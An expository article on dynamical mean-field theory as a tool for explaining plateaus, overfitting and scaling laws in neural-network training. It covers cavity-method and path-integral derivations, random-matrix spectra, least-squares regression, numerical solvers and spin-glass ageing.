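# Dynamical mean-field equations as explanations of timescale separation and scaling laws in neural-network training

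## Background: training curves and the idea of a mean-field equation

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) is a method from statistical physics for tracking a large number of variables that interact through random couplings. It replaces the collection with one typical variable, subject to random noise and a memory of its past. The noise and memory are chosen so that the typical variable reproduces the averages of the collection. Physicists devised DMFT for spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random signs and strengths. More recently, theorists have applied it to neural-network training, where the variables are the network's weights and the randomness comes from the data and the weights' starting values.

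A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The train loss is the average over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over new examples from the same source. DMFT is meant to explain how these two losses change over training time.

### What training curves look like

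In some training curves, the loss drops quickly, stays nearly flat for a long time, and then drops again. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks that stay stuck for long periods because their neurons have not yet specialised. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) plots how the neurons move in such a case, using a network of ten neurons trained to imitate a network of two. At first all ten pointed midway between the two target directions, and they split evenly between them only in the last phase of learning.

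If training reuses a limited set of examples, the test loss can start to rise while the train loss keeps falling, which is called overfitting. Reuse makes almost no difference early in training, but its effect accumulates, so overfitting tends to come late. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) trained language models of several widths on Wikipedia text. Wider models were always better when trained on 100 million tokens (word fragments) without repetition, but they could overfit and lose their lead when trained repeatedly on only 5 million.

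The third regularity concerns large models and long runs, where the loss falls roughly as a power of whatever resource is in short supply. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. The test loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.076, as the number of training tokens to the power −0.095, and as the amount of computation to the power −0.050. These exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the result is useful because the same powers hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets researchers use small runs to predict the loss of large ones.

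### The standard formula and its weak points

Kaplan's group also fitted size and training time together, as a sum of two power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant and counted tokens instead of steps. (When no example repeats, tokens are just steps times batch size, so either will serve as a clock.) Theorists now usually write

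L(t,N) = L_0 + c_t t^(−r_t) + c_N N^(−r_N),

where t is training time, N is the number of parameters, and L_0 is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training or size removes. The constants c_t and c_N and the exponents r_t and r_N depend on the data and the architecture.

The formula implies a rule for spending a budget. Computation F grows in proportion to N times t, so at fixed F a larger network gets fewer steps. Substituting t = F/N and minimising over N gives

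N ∝ F^(r_t/(r_t + r_N)), t ∝ F^(r_N/(r_t + r_N)), L − L_0 ∝ F^(−r_t r_N/(r_t + r_N)).

Compute-optimal scaling means dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training so as to minimize loss. The resource with the smaller exponent should grow faster, because loss falls more slowly as that resource increases. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.76 for steps and 0.076 for parameters, so they recommended spending additional compute mainly on larger models. With batch size also free to vary, they found that the number of parameters N should rise with compute F as F^0.73, and the number of steps only as F^0.03. Hoffmann's group found nearly equal exponents for parameters and tokens, which means that the two should grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore nearly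 constant. The usual figure is twenty tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's group tested the rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training compute.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the sharp disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann about allocation to Kaplan's use of early, unconverged stretches of training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites experiments that traced it to how computation was counted, how the learning rate was warmed up and how the optimiser was tuned. Fits of the loss formula that leave out L_0, as some earlier ones did, severely underestimate the exponents according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), and with L_0 present the loss should bend on a logarithmic plot instead of forming a straight line.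 *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's fitted formula becomes less accurate as the gap in computation widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs to be predicted.

Matching one published exponent to the second decimal is therefore weak evidence for a theory. It is harder to explain why the two terms are power laws at all, and which properties of the data and the network determine r_t and r_N.

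### Gradient flow, kernels and lazy training

Gradient descent moves the weights w a small distance, set by the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers the train loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in practical use, estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples. If the step shrinks towards zero and the batch is the whole training set, the path becomes a smooth curve, gradient flow:

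dw/dt = −∇(train loss).

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that for small steps SGD behaves like gradient flow with added noise, whose variance is proportional to η divided by the batch size. Most of the theory uses the square loss, the average of (f(x) − y)² for output f(x) and desired answer y. It also tends to use a teacher-student set-up, in which a known function, the teacher, generates the answers and the network, the student, is trained to recover it. This is useful because the theorist knows the right answer and can express the test loss through the student's distance from the teacher.

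The width m of a network is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. For two layers,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i · x),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the w_i are first-layer weights and the a_i are second-layer, or readout, weights. The neurons' outputs σ(w_i · x) are the network's features.

How far the features move depends on that prefactor. With 1/√m in place of 1/m, and a learning rate to suit, each weight in a very wide network needs to move only slightly for the output to change a great deal. The features stay where they started, and the network behaves as a linear model. This is lazy training. A fixed similarity measure between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), then governs everything:

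K(x,x') = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x').

The kernel has eigenfunctions φ_k with eigenvalues λ_k. Under gradient flow with unlimited data, the error along φ_k shrinks as e^(−λ_k t), so λ_k is the rate at which the model learns that component of the target. When the eigenvalues are widely spread, the model learns different components at widely different times.

With the 1/m prefactor and a correspondingly larger learning rate, the features move by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens, and the kernel changes during training. This behavior is called feature learning. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, connects lazy training and feature learning with a single parameter, κ, which divides the output and whose square multiplies the learning rate. As κ goes to zero, the kernel stays at its initial value, and training is lazy.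 At large κ, the features change substantially. Lazy training is much easier to analyze, and much of the exact theory covers that case, although real networks do learn features.

### Three theories under one name

The phrase "mean-field" is a nuisance in this literature, because it covers theories that take different things to infinity.

In the first, width goes to infinity. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), and several other groups at about the same time, stopped following individual neurons and followed their distribution ρ over the possible weights θ = (a, w). Under gradient flow this density obeys a partial differential equation,

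∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)),

in which the potential Ψ that moves each neuron depends on where all the others are. The equation can describe feature learning, but it lives in a space with as many dimensions as one neuron has weights, which makes numbers hard to extract when the inputs are large.

Saad and Solla (1995) kept the width fixed and took the input dimension d to infinity, with a new random example at every step. The test loss then depends only on overlaps: the scalar products of the student's weight vectors with one another, Q, and with the teacher's, M. For m student neurons and k teacher neurons that leaves m(m + k) numbers, which obey ordinary differential equations of the form

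dM/dt = A(Q,M), dQ/dt = B(Q,M) + (η/m) V(Q,M).

The last term comes from the randomness of the individual examples. Because of it, a network trained this way can level off at a positive error even where gradient flow would learn the teacher perfectly.

DMFT keeps track of pairs of times. It takes the input dimension and the number of training examples P to infinity together, at a fixed ratio, and it allows examples to return. Returning examples are what make a memory necessary: when the network meets an example again, its weights already carry the effect of the earlier meeting. Two functions hold the required information. For variables h_1, ..., h_n,

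C(t,t') = (1/n) Σ_i h_i(t) h_i(t'), R(t,t') = (1/n) Σ_i ∂h_i(t)/∂j_i(t').

The correlation function C is the average overlap between the state at time t and the state at time t'. The response function R is the average effect at time t of a small push j given at the earlier time t'. If h is the difference between teacher and student weights in plain linear regression, the diagonal C(t,t) is the test loss, apart from any noise in the answers. A second correlation function, built from the errors on the training examples, has the train loss on its diagonal. The gap between train and test loss can therefore be computed from the equations, whereas one-pass training has no such gap. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, warn that their use of "mean-field" is unrelated to the width of a hidden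 layer. Later authors have also applied the method to wide networks, with random initial weights as the source of disorder.

The three descriptions agree in certain limits. In the Saad-Solla equations, the term V vanishes as η/m goes to zero, leaving gradient flow on the test loss. Veiga and colleagues analyzed the case where width and learning rate both vary with d. If η/m shrinks as a power of d, the student can learn the teacher perfectly. If the ratio stays constant, the loss settles on a plateau set by the noise in the answers.

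If the width then grows as well, the Saad-Solla equations lead to a description in terms of the distribution of neurons. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs and a rotationally symmetric start, this description only needs to track each neuron's overlaps with the teacher and the length of the rest of its weight vector. The resulting error in the test loss shrinks as 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with training time, so it is of little use for very long runs.

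In linear regression, as the data become unlimited (P/d grows), the noise on the typical weight error vanishes and the DMFT memory term shrinks to an instantaneous response, which leaves an ordinary differential equation. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) reports the same simplification, to a single scalar equation, for linear models whose coefficients are products of trained weights. For wide networks, taking κ to zero in the DMFT equations recovers the fixed-kernel dynamics of lazy training. According to Huang and Deng, DMFT differs in viewpoint from the theory of the neuron distribution, because it follows the whole path of a representative neuron rather than a density from moment to moment.

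### From spin glasses to learning

Sompolinsky and Zippelius published a dynamical theory of spin glasses in 1981 and 1982, and in 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied the same approach to neural networks with random recurrent connections, which have no energy function to minimise. Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993), in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, took a model simple enough for C and R to satisfy two closed equations and solved them at long times. They found ageing: after a waiting time t_w, the correlation decays at a rate inversely proportional to t_w, so the system changes more slowly as it gets older. Their method treats short and long time lags separately and then matches the solutions, and similar methods are used in the theory of training. In 2020, Mignacco and colleagues applied the equations to supervised learning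 with reused data, for a single-layer network classifying points from two or three Gaussian clouds. Earlier applications to statistical inference had offered no natural way to compare train and test error. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) made the approach mathematically rigorous, and Bordelon and colleagues applied it to scaling laws in 2024. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, used it to treat gradient flow, noisy training and Bayesian inference in one framework.

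### Notation

The papers reuse a few letters for unrelated quantities. For example, α can mean the ratio of examples to dimensions, the size of the initial weights or a scaling exponent. The table gives each symbol one meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning here | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| t | training time; under gradient flow, steps times learning rate η | steps or tokens in scaling-law fits |
| N, m | number of trained parameters; width | width is p in Arnaboldi and colleagues |
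| P, d | number of training examples; input dimension | P/d is α in Mignacco and colleagues |
| F | computation | usually C, which here always means a correlation |
| r_t, r_N | exponents of the loss in time and in model size | α_S and α_N in Kaplan and colleagues |
| b | spectral exponent: λ_k ~ k^(−b) | α in some papers |
| β | source exponent: the target's variance beyond mode k falls as k^(−bβ), so a low β means a hard task | Bordelon and colleagues use a, with a − 1 = bβ |
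| κ | feature-learning strength, zero for lazy training | γ in Bordelon |
| γ(t) | weight scale: size of the second-layer weights divided by √m | γ is the learning rate in Veiga and colleagues |

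## How the equations are derived and solved

The cavity method is the most direct way to derive DMFT equations. It compares a system of N variables with the same system after one more variable is added. If N is large, the added variable changes each of the others only slightly, so a first-order expansion is enough to calculate those changes and their effect on the added variable. The added variable is also statistically equivalent to the original ones, so an equation for it applies to all of them.

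The simplest case involves no learning. N variables h = (h_1, ..., h_N) obey

dh/dt = −Mh + j(t),

where j(t) is a small external push whose only purpose is to define the response function. M is a symmetric random matrix with entries M_kl = A_kl/√N, and each A_kl = A_lk is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one. The factor 1/√N keeps the total force on each variable of order one as N grows. Gradient flow on a quadratic loss has the same form, with the second derivatives of the loss in place of M.

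### Adding one variable

Let a new variable h_0 join, with couplings a_1, ..., a_N to the others. It obeys

dh_0/dt = −(1/√N) Σ_k a_k h̃_k(t) + j_0(t),

where the tilde marks the paths that the old variables follow once h_0 is present. Because M is symmetric, h_0 acts on each old variable through the same coupling. The equation for h_k gains a term −a_k h_0/√N, which has the same effect as a small change in the push j_k. To first order, then,

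h̃_k(t) = h_k(t) − (1/√N) Σ_l ∫ [∂h_k(t)/∂j_l(t')] a_l h_0(t') dt',

with the integral running over all earlier times t'. Substituting this into the equation for h_0 gives

dh_0/dt = −(1/√N) Σ_k a_k h_k(t) + (1/N) Σ_k,l ∫ a_k a_l [∂h_k(t)/∂j_l(t')] h_0(t') dt' + j_0(t).

The single sum is a noise term. Its paths h_k(t) are those of the system before the new variable was added, so they are independent of the couplings a_k. By the central limit theorem, the sum is a Gaussian process u(t), and its covariance between times t and t' is (1/N) Σ_k h_k(t)h_k(t'), which is the correlation function C(t,t').

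The double sum stops being random as N grows. Where k = l, the factor a_k² averages to one, and these terms add up to the response function R(t,t'). Where k and l differ, the terms have random signs and their total is only of order 1/√N. Since nothing distinguishes h_0 from the other variables, the index can go:

dh/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t,t') h(t') dt' + j(t), with ⟨u(t)u(t')⟩ = C(t,t').

The angle brackets stand for an average over the noise. Two self-consistency conditions close the equations:

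C(t,t') = ⟨h(t)h(t')⟩, R(t,t') = ⟨∂h(t)/∂j(t')⟩.

*Building Intuition for Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Blumenthal, 2025) explains why the derivation adds a new variable to the system. The force on any variable is a sum of many random terms, but treating it only as Gaussian noise would omit the feedback that the variable receives through the others. Each variable moves each of the others by an amount of order 1/√N, and each of them returns an effect smaller by another factor of √N. In the symmetric case, these N returns of size 1/N have the same sign on average, so together they are as large as the noise.

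The memory term thus depends on the correlation Γ between the coupling from k to l and the coupling from l to k. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives the general case, in which the memory term carries a factor Γ. This correlation is 1 for symmetric couplings and −1 for antisymmetric ones, which make the variables oscillate. If the two couplings are independent, as in the random recurrent networks that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied, Γ is zero and the memory term disappears, so the shortcut gives the right answer. Gradient flow keeps the memory term because its couplings form a matrix of second derivatives, which is always symmetric.

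Blumenthal interprets different draws of the noise u(t) as different variables in the same system, which is deterministic once M and the starting values are fixed. This interpretation works if averages over the variables hardly depend on the particular matrix M, a property called self-averaging. Blumenthal proves self-averaging for a linear model by showing that the variance of these averages across matrices shrinks as 1/N. Cavity-method derivations for nonlinear models usually assume it.

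### The response function and the eigenvalues

Differentiating the effective equation with respect to the push j(t') gives an equation for R alone:

∂R(t,t')/∂t = δ(t − t') + ∫ R(t,s) R(s,t') ds.

M does not change with time, so R depends only on the lag τ = t − t'. A Fourier transform, R(ω) = ∫ R(τ) e^(−iωτ) dτ with i the imaginary unit, turns the integral into a product:

iω R(ω) = 1 + R(ω)², so R(ω) = ½ [iω − √((iω)² − 4)].

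The quadratic equation has a second root, with a plus sign, and the choice matters. A unit push makes h jump by one at once, so R(τ) jumps from zero to one at τ = 0, and a jump of that size forces R(ω) to decay as 1/(iω) at high frequency. If the square root is the one that approaches iω at high frequency, the minus sign gives this decay and the plus sign gives a function that grows. The literature is not consistent here. Bordelon has the minus sign, while Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, print a plus, although the eigenvalue density they go on to state is the correct one. Baron puts an explicit sign factor in front of the root, which settles the matter. (Strictly, the transform should be a Laplace transform, with a variable of large enough real part in place of iω. Some eigenvalues of this M are negative, and pushes in those directions grow.)

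R is useful beyond DMFT because it contains the eigenvalues of M. A push along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λτ). Averaging over all directions gives

R(τ) = (1/N) Tr e^(−Mτ) = ∫ ρ(λ) e^(−λτ) dλ, R(ω) = ∫ ρ(λ)/(iω + λ) dλ,

where ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues. To recover ρ, one sets iω = −λ − iε, lets ε shrink to zero, and divides the imaginary part of R by π. For the Gaussian matrix this yields

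ρ(λ) = √(4 − λ²)/(2π) for λ between −2 and 2, and zero elsewhere.

This is the semicircle law, which Eugene Wigner found in the 1950s while studying the energy levels of large nuclei. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared it with a histogram of the eigenvalues of a single random matrix with 8,000 rows, and the two matched closely.

Since eigenvalues are learning speeds, R(τ) in a training problem is a mixture of exponential decays at all those speeds, which need not look exponential. For example, if an extra decay term −2h shifts the semicircle so that it runs from 0 to 4, the response falls as τ^(−3/2), because some directions are always slow enough to still be decaying.

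An equation for C follows from multiplying the effective equation by h(t') and averaging. The average of u(t)h(t') is not zero, since h has been responding to u all along. A standard identity for Gaussian variables gives it as an integral of C times R, and the result is

∂C(t,t')/∂t = ∫_0^t R(t,s) C(s,t') ds + ∫_0^t' C(t,s) R(t',s) ds.

For a symmetric M and independent random starting values of unit variance, the solution is C(t,t') = R(t + t'), so the eigenvalues of M determine C as well as R. This is special to symmetric matrices. In other cases, including the random-feature model discussed later, two systems can have the same eigenvalues but different loss curves, so the loss must be computed from C.

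### Least-squares regression

In linear regression the random matrix comes from the data. Each of the P training samples is a vector ψ_μ of N independent Gaussian numbers with unit variance, and P and N go to infinity at a fixed ratio. There is one trained weight per input, so N is both the number of parameters and the input dimension. With teacher weights w* and student weights w, the answers and the student's outputs are

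y_μ = w* · ψ_μ/√N + ε_μ, f(ψ_μ) = w · ψ_μ/√N,

where ε_μ is label noise with variance σ². (This σ has nothing to do with the nonlinear function of the previous section.)

The derivation follows two sets of errors. The weight error h = w* − w has one entry for each weight, and the sample error Δ_μ = y_μ − f(ψ_μ) has one for each training sample. Gradient flow on the train loss, with a learning rate of N/2 so that the weights change over times of order one, gives

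dh/dt = −(√N/P) Σ_μ ψ_μ Δ_μ(t), Δ_μ(t) = ψ_μ · h(t)/√N + ε_μ.

Keeping both h and Δ leaves each equation linear in the data, so the cavity argument works as before, once for each field. Eliminating Δ would give back an equation of the form dh/dt = −Mh plus a noise term, where M = (1/P) Σ_μ ψ_μ ψ_μᵀ is quadratic in the data.

Adding a weight h_0 means adding one more input to every sample. This shifts each sample error by an amount of order 1/√N, all the sample errors respond, and their response changes the force on h_0. Adding a sample means that its error Δ_0 pushes slightly on every weight. The weights respond, and their response changes Δ_0. In both cases the unperturbed part becomes Gaussian noise and the returning part becomes a memory integral:

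dh/dt = u_h(t) − ∫_0^t R_Δ(t,t') h(t') dt',

Δ(t) = u_Δ(t) + ε − (N/P) ∫_0^t R_h(t,t') Δ(t') dt'.

The noises have mean zero and covariances

⟨u_h(t)u_h(t')⟩ = (N/P) C_Δ(t,t'), ⟨u_Δ(t)u_Δ(t')⟩ = C_h(t,t'),

and the self-consistency conditions are

C_h(t,t') = ⟨h(t)h(t')⟩, C_Δ(t,t') = ⟨Δ(t)Δ(t')⟩,

R_h(t,t') = ⟨∂h(t)/∂u_h(t')⟩, R_Δ(t,t') = ⟨∂Δ(t)/∂u_Δ(t')⟩.

(Bordelon and Pehlevan drop the factor N/P from the covariance of u_h when they collect their equations, but it is there in their derivation and in Bordelon's tutorial.) Both losses can be read off the diagonals:

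L_test(t) = C_h(t,t) + σ², L_train(t) = C_Δ(t,t).

### What the memory terms do

Both memory terms represent the effect of reusing the same data. In the equation for Δ, u_Δ(t) + ε is the error the student would make on an unseen sample, and its variance equals the test loss. For a training sample, the error Δ(t') at each earlier time t' moved the weights in the direction that reduces that error, and R_h(t,t') measures how much of that movement remains at time t. The integral subtracts the accumulated effect and is the only reason the train loss differs from the test loss in this model.

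The memory term in the equation for h is less obvious. R_Δ has an instantaneous part, because perturbing a sample's error changes that error at once. This part contributes −h(t), the ordinary pull of gradient flow towards the teacher. The rest of R_Δ is delayed and weakens the pull. A wrong weight affects the errors on all P samples, and the other weights adjust to reduce those errors, even though they did not cause them. When the same samples are used again, part of the error that would have corrected the wrong weight is gone. This could not happen with fresh samples at every moment, because the other weights would not yet have adjusted to them.

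The noise u_h also comes from limited data. In a finite sample, each input is correlated by chance with the remaining errors, and these correlations push its weight in a random direction. The size of the push depends on C_Δ, and so partly on the label noise that the student is fitting.

Since M is constant, the response functions again depend only on the lag, and in frequency space they satisfy

R_h(ω) = 1/(iω + R_Δ(ω)), R_Δ(ω) = 1/(1 + (N/P) R_h(ω)).

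This is another quadratic equation. The step from response to eigenvalues now produces the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard result for the covariance matrix of random data. The nonzero eigenvalues lie between λ_− = (1 − √(N/P))² and λ_+ = (1 + √(N/P))², with density

ρ(λ) = (P/N) √((λ_+ − λ)(λ − λ_−))/(2πλ).

With four samples per weight, the learning speeds range from 0.25 to 2.25, and all directions take comparable times to learn. With 1.21 samples per weight, the slowest speed is about 0.008, and the slowest direction takes about 120 units of time. If there are fewer samples than weights, a fraction 1 − P/N of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The data do not constrain the weights in those directions, so training cannot correct errors there, however long it runs.

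The low-frequency limit gives the losses at the end of training. Bordelon and Pehlevan take teacher weights of unit mean square. If the student starts from zero, then

L_test → σ² P/(P − N) for P > N,

L_test → 1 − P/N + σ² N/(N − P) for P < N.

With noisy labels, the test loss diverges when the number of samples P equals the number of weights N. When P > N, the memory term eventually makes the error on each training sample 1 − N/P times what it would be on a fresh sample, so the final train loss is (1 − N/P)² times the final test loss. With two samples per weight, the test loss ends at 2σ² and the train loss at σ²/2, a quarter as large. Without label noise, the test loss never rises during training because M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so overfitting in this model requires noisy labels.

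The separate terms in the equations also let us identify the source of an error. Averaging the weights of E students, each with its own data set, divides the covariance of the noise u_h by E because the students' noises are independent, but it does not change the memory terms. With noiseless labels and half as many samples as weights, a single student ends with a test loss of 0.5, and an average over a great many students ends at 0.25. So half of the single student's error came from its particular sample, and the other half would have arisen with any sample of that size.

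Bordelon and Pehlevan's simulations with N = 1,000 agree closely with the theory over the whole loss curve. However, it is unrealistic to assume that the inputs have equal variance in all directions. If they vary more in some directions than in others, each direction k has its own equation, in which the eigenvalue λ_k multiplies the term that pulls the weights towards the teacher. Derivations of scaling laws start from these equations.

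### The path-integral derivation

The same equations follow from a path integral, an integral over every possible history of the system. The derivation starts from a generating function Z, whose derivatives give the averages of h, and inserts a delta function at every time step to force the histories to obey the equations of motion. Writing each delta function as a Fourier integral introduces an auxiliary variable ĥ(t) and makes M appear linearly in an exponent, where the average over a Gaussian matrix is easy. After averaging, the N variables interact only through C and R, and Z takes the form ∫ exp(−N S[C,R]), where S is of order one and the notation omits a few auxiliary functions. For large N, the point where S is stationary dominates the integral, and the conditions for stationarity are the DMFT equations. Baron points out that this calculation derives the decoupling of the variables,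 which the cavity argument has to assume. The method also describes finite systems. The second derivatives of S at the stationary point show that C and R fluctuate between systems by order 1/√N, and the third derivatives give a shift in their averages of order 1/N.

These corrections are small at any fixed time. In *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019), Roy, Biroli and colleagues caution that the equations hold only for times that do not diverge with system size, since the neglected terms may matter on longer timescales.

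### Solving the equations numerically

Frequency space helped because M was constant. Once a network learns features, its kernel changes, R depends on both times separately, and a numerical solution is usually needed. If the effective process is still Gaussian, as it is for linear networks and some spin glasses, C and R obey closed equations. Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMITE*, write them in a general form:

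∂C(t,t')/∂t = ∫_0^t K(t,s) C(s,t') ds + ∫_0^t' D(t,s) R(t',s) ds + F(t,t'),

∂R(t,t')/∂t = δ(t − t') + ∫_t'^t K(t,s) R(s,t') ds.

F represents external driving, and the kernels K and D depend on C and R. In the random-matrix example, K = R, D = C, and F = 0.

All the integrals run over the past, so a program can step forward in time and fill in a triangular table of values at pairs t' ≤ t. Step n adds about n entries, one for each earlier time, and each requires an integral over up to n stored values. The step therefore takes about n² operations, and a run of T steps takes about T³. *Far from equilibrium field theory for strongly coupled light and matter* (2023) gives the same count for two-time equations in quantum optics. However fast the integrals are, a program using a uniform grid must still compute and store about T²/2 entries, so time and memory grow at least as T². If R depends only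 on the lag, only one row of R is needed, and direct integration takes about T² operations.

The computation needed to solve the DMFT equations does not depend on N, which is their main advantage over simulating the system itself. Simulating N densely coupled variables for T steps takes about N²T operations, and the simulation usually has to be repeated several times with different random matrices. By this count, DMFT takes less computation when T is well below N, but for very long runs a simulation of moderate size can take less.

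This is a problem because the theory is supposed to explain long runs. Lang and colleagues report that programs with uniform grids reliably reach times of about 1,000, which at a step of 0.1 requires 50 million entries each for C and R. Reaching a time of ten million with the same step would take 5 × 10^15 entries, or about 40 petabytes, for each function. Some earlier programs lengthened the time step as the run went on, which worked for the simplest spherical spin glass but became unstable for models with several kinds of interaction. Lang's group instead used a grid that is fine where C and R change quickly, chiefly near t = t', and coarse elsewhere. They interpolated between the grid points and regularly thinned the stored past. Their program reached times of about ten million, and its running time eventually grows only in proportion to the time simulated. They tested it on spin glasses,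 but it can be adapted to other equations of this form.

If the effective process is nonlinear, h is no longer Gaussian, and there is usually no closed pair of equations for C and R. Roy and colleagues, who were studying ecosystems of many interacting species, solved this case by iteration:

1. Guess C and R for the whole time interval.
2. Draw many noise paths with covariance C.
3. Solve the one-variable equation along each path, using the guessed R in the memory term.
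4. Average over the paths to obtain new versions of C and R.
5. Mix 30% of the new functions with 70% of the old ones, and return to step 2.

Without the mixing, the functions jumped about instead of settling. In one test with 400 time steps and 100,000 paths, the results came within 2% of the known stationary solution. R is the hardest quantity to estimate. It can be computed from the correlation between the noise and the solution, but this needs many paths. Differentiating the equation along each path needs fewer paths but more computation per path. Because each path has its own memory integral, the computation again grows at least as T². Roy's group suggested solving one slice of time after another, so that early times need not be recomputed while later ones converge.

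The DMFT solution agreed very well with direct simulations when the ecosystem had a single stable state. When the ecosystem was chaotic, simulations with 200 species were still far from the DMFT result, and approached it only as the number of species grew.

The equations for wide networks with nonlinear neurons can be solved by sampling in much the same way, but their correlation functions depend on pairs of training examples as well as pairs of times. With P examples and T time steps, each function has (PT)² entries, so solving the full equations numerically is practical only for small data sets and short runs.

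## How long-time behaviour is extracted

A numerical solution of the DMFT equations stops at a finite time, and a curve that looks flat there may still be falling. Theorists therefore work out late behaviour analytically, by assuming a form for C and R at large times and checking that it solves the equations.

### Zero frequency

The easiest case is a response that depends only on the lag τ. If R(τ) settles to a constant, the final-value theorem gives that constant from the transform near zero frequency:

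lim R(τ) as τ → ∞ = lim iω R(ω) as ω → 0.

If the constant is zero, the way R(ω) behaves near ω = 0 also shows how R(τ) decays. Take the random symmetric matrix of the previous section with the extra decay term −2h, so that its eigenvalues run from 0 to 4. The extra term changes iω to iω + 2 in the formula for R(ω):

R(ω) = ½ [iω + 2 − √(iω(iω + 4))] ≈ 1 − √(iω) + iω/2.

Multiplying by iω and letting ω go to zero gives zero, so every push eventually dies out. If R(τ) decayed exponentially, R(ω) would contain only whole powers of iω near zero. The square root produces the power law mentioned earlier, and its coefficient gives the constant:

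R(τ) ≈ τ^(−3/2)/(2√π).

The eigenvalues give the same answer. Their density near zero is √λ/π, and averaging e^(−λτ) over it gives τ^(−3/2) with the same constant. At τ = 10 the exact response is 0.00875 and the formula gives 0.00892. In general, if the density behaves as λ^c near zero, the response falls as τ^(−(c+1)). If there is a gap between zero and the smallest eigenvalue, the decay is exponential.

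For least-squares regression, the two response equations combine into

iω R_h = 1 − R_h/(1 + (N/P) R_h).

The low-frequency behaviour of R_h(ω) depends on whether the number of samples P is larger than, smaller than or equal to the number of weights N. With more samples than weights, R_h(ω) tends to the finite value P/(P − N), and a perturbation of the weights decays exponentially. With fewer samples than weights, R_h(ω) diverges as (1 − P/N)/(iω), so R_h(τ) levels off at 1 − P/N, the fraction of directions that the data do not constrain. With equal numbers, R_h(ω) diverges as 1/√(iω), and R_h(τ) falls only as 1/√(πτ). For equal numbers, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) calculated in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* that the test loss of a student trained on noisy labels grows at late times as 0.66 σ²√t.

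### Ageing

Some systems never reach a state in which only the lag matters. The standard example is the spherical p-spin model, which Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved at long times. It has N variables s_i, with Σ s_i² = N, and an energy that sums over all groups of p variables:

H = −Σ J_(i1...ip) s_i1 ... s_ip, with p ≥ 3.

The couplings J are independent Gaussian numbers with variance p!/(2N^(p−1)). The variables start in a random state and move toward lower energy while thermal noise at temperature T perturbs them.

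In thermal equilibrium, the fluctuation-dissipation relation ties the response to the correlation:

R(τ) = −(1/T) dC(τ)/dτ.

The same thermal noise drives the fluctuations and the relaxation after a push, so measuring one is enough to predict the other. Below a temperature T_d, this relation holds in the p-spin model only at short time lags. *The p-spin spherical spin glass model* gives the formula for T_d, whose value is 0.612 for p = 3.

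Below T_d the correlation falls in two stages. It drops quickly from 1 to a plateau q, and then falls from q towards zero at a speed that depends on the system's age. For t' < t, the second stage is

C(t,t') = q (t'/t)^ν,

with an exponent ν between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so a system of age 1,000 takes 1,000 units of time to change as much as a system of age 10 changes in 10. In this stage the response is x times what the fluctuation-dissipation relation predicts:

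R(t,t') = (x/T) ∂C(t,t')/∂t', with x = (p − 2)(1 − q)/q.

The slow motion therefore behaves as if it had the higher temperature T/x. For p = 3, the plateau value q is the larger solution of 3q(1 − q)² = T². At T = 0.6, this gives q = 0.52 and x = 0.93. At T = 0.5, it gives q = 0.64 and x = 0.57, so the effective temperature of the slow motion is 0.88.

At T = 0.6, two independent equilibrium states of the model have an average overlap of zero. Bordelon interprets the gap between this value and the plateau as a failure to reach equilibrium in any time that does not grow with N. The energy also stays too high, approaching −1.155 per variable at low temperature and p = 3, whereas the lowest possible energy is about −1.172. Above the threshold of −1.155, the points where the force vanishes are typically saddles, from which the energy can still decrease, while below it they are typically minima,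 which the dynamics do not reach.

Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the energy approaches this threshold at low temperature, thirty years after the prediction. The proof does not use the ageing solution, because nobody had rigorously analysed the equations for C and R when p ≥ 3, except at high temperature. It also does not cover gradient flow, the usual model of training, which has no thermal noise. Sellke could not show that gradient flow reaches the threshold in a time independent of N.

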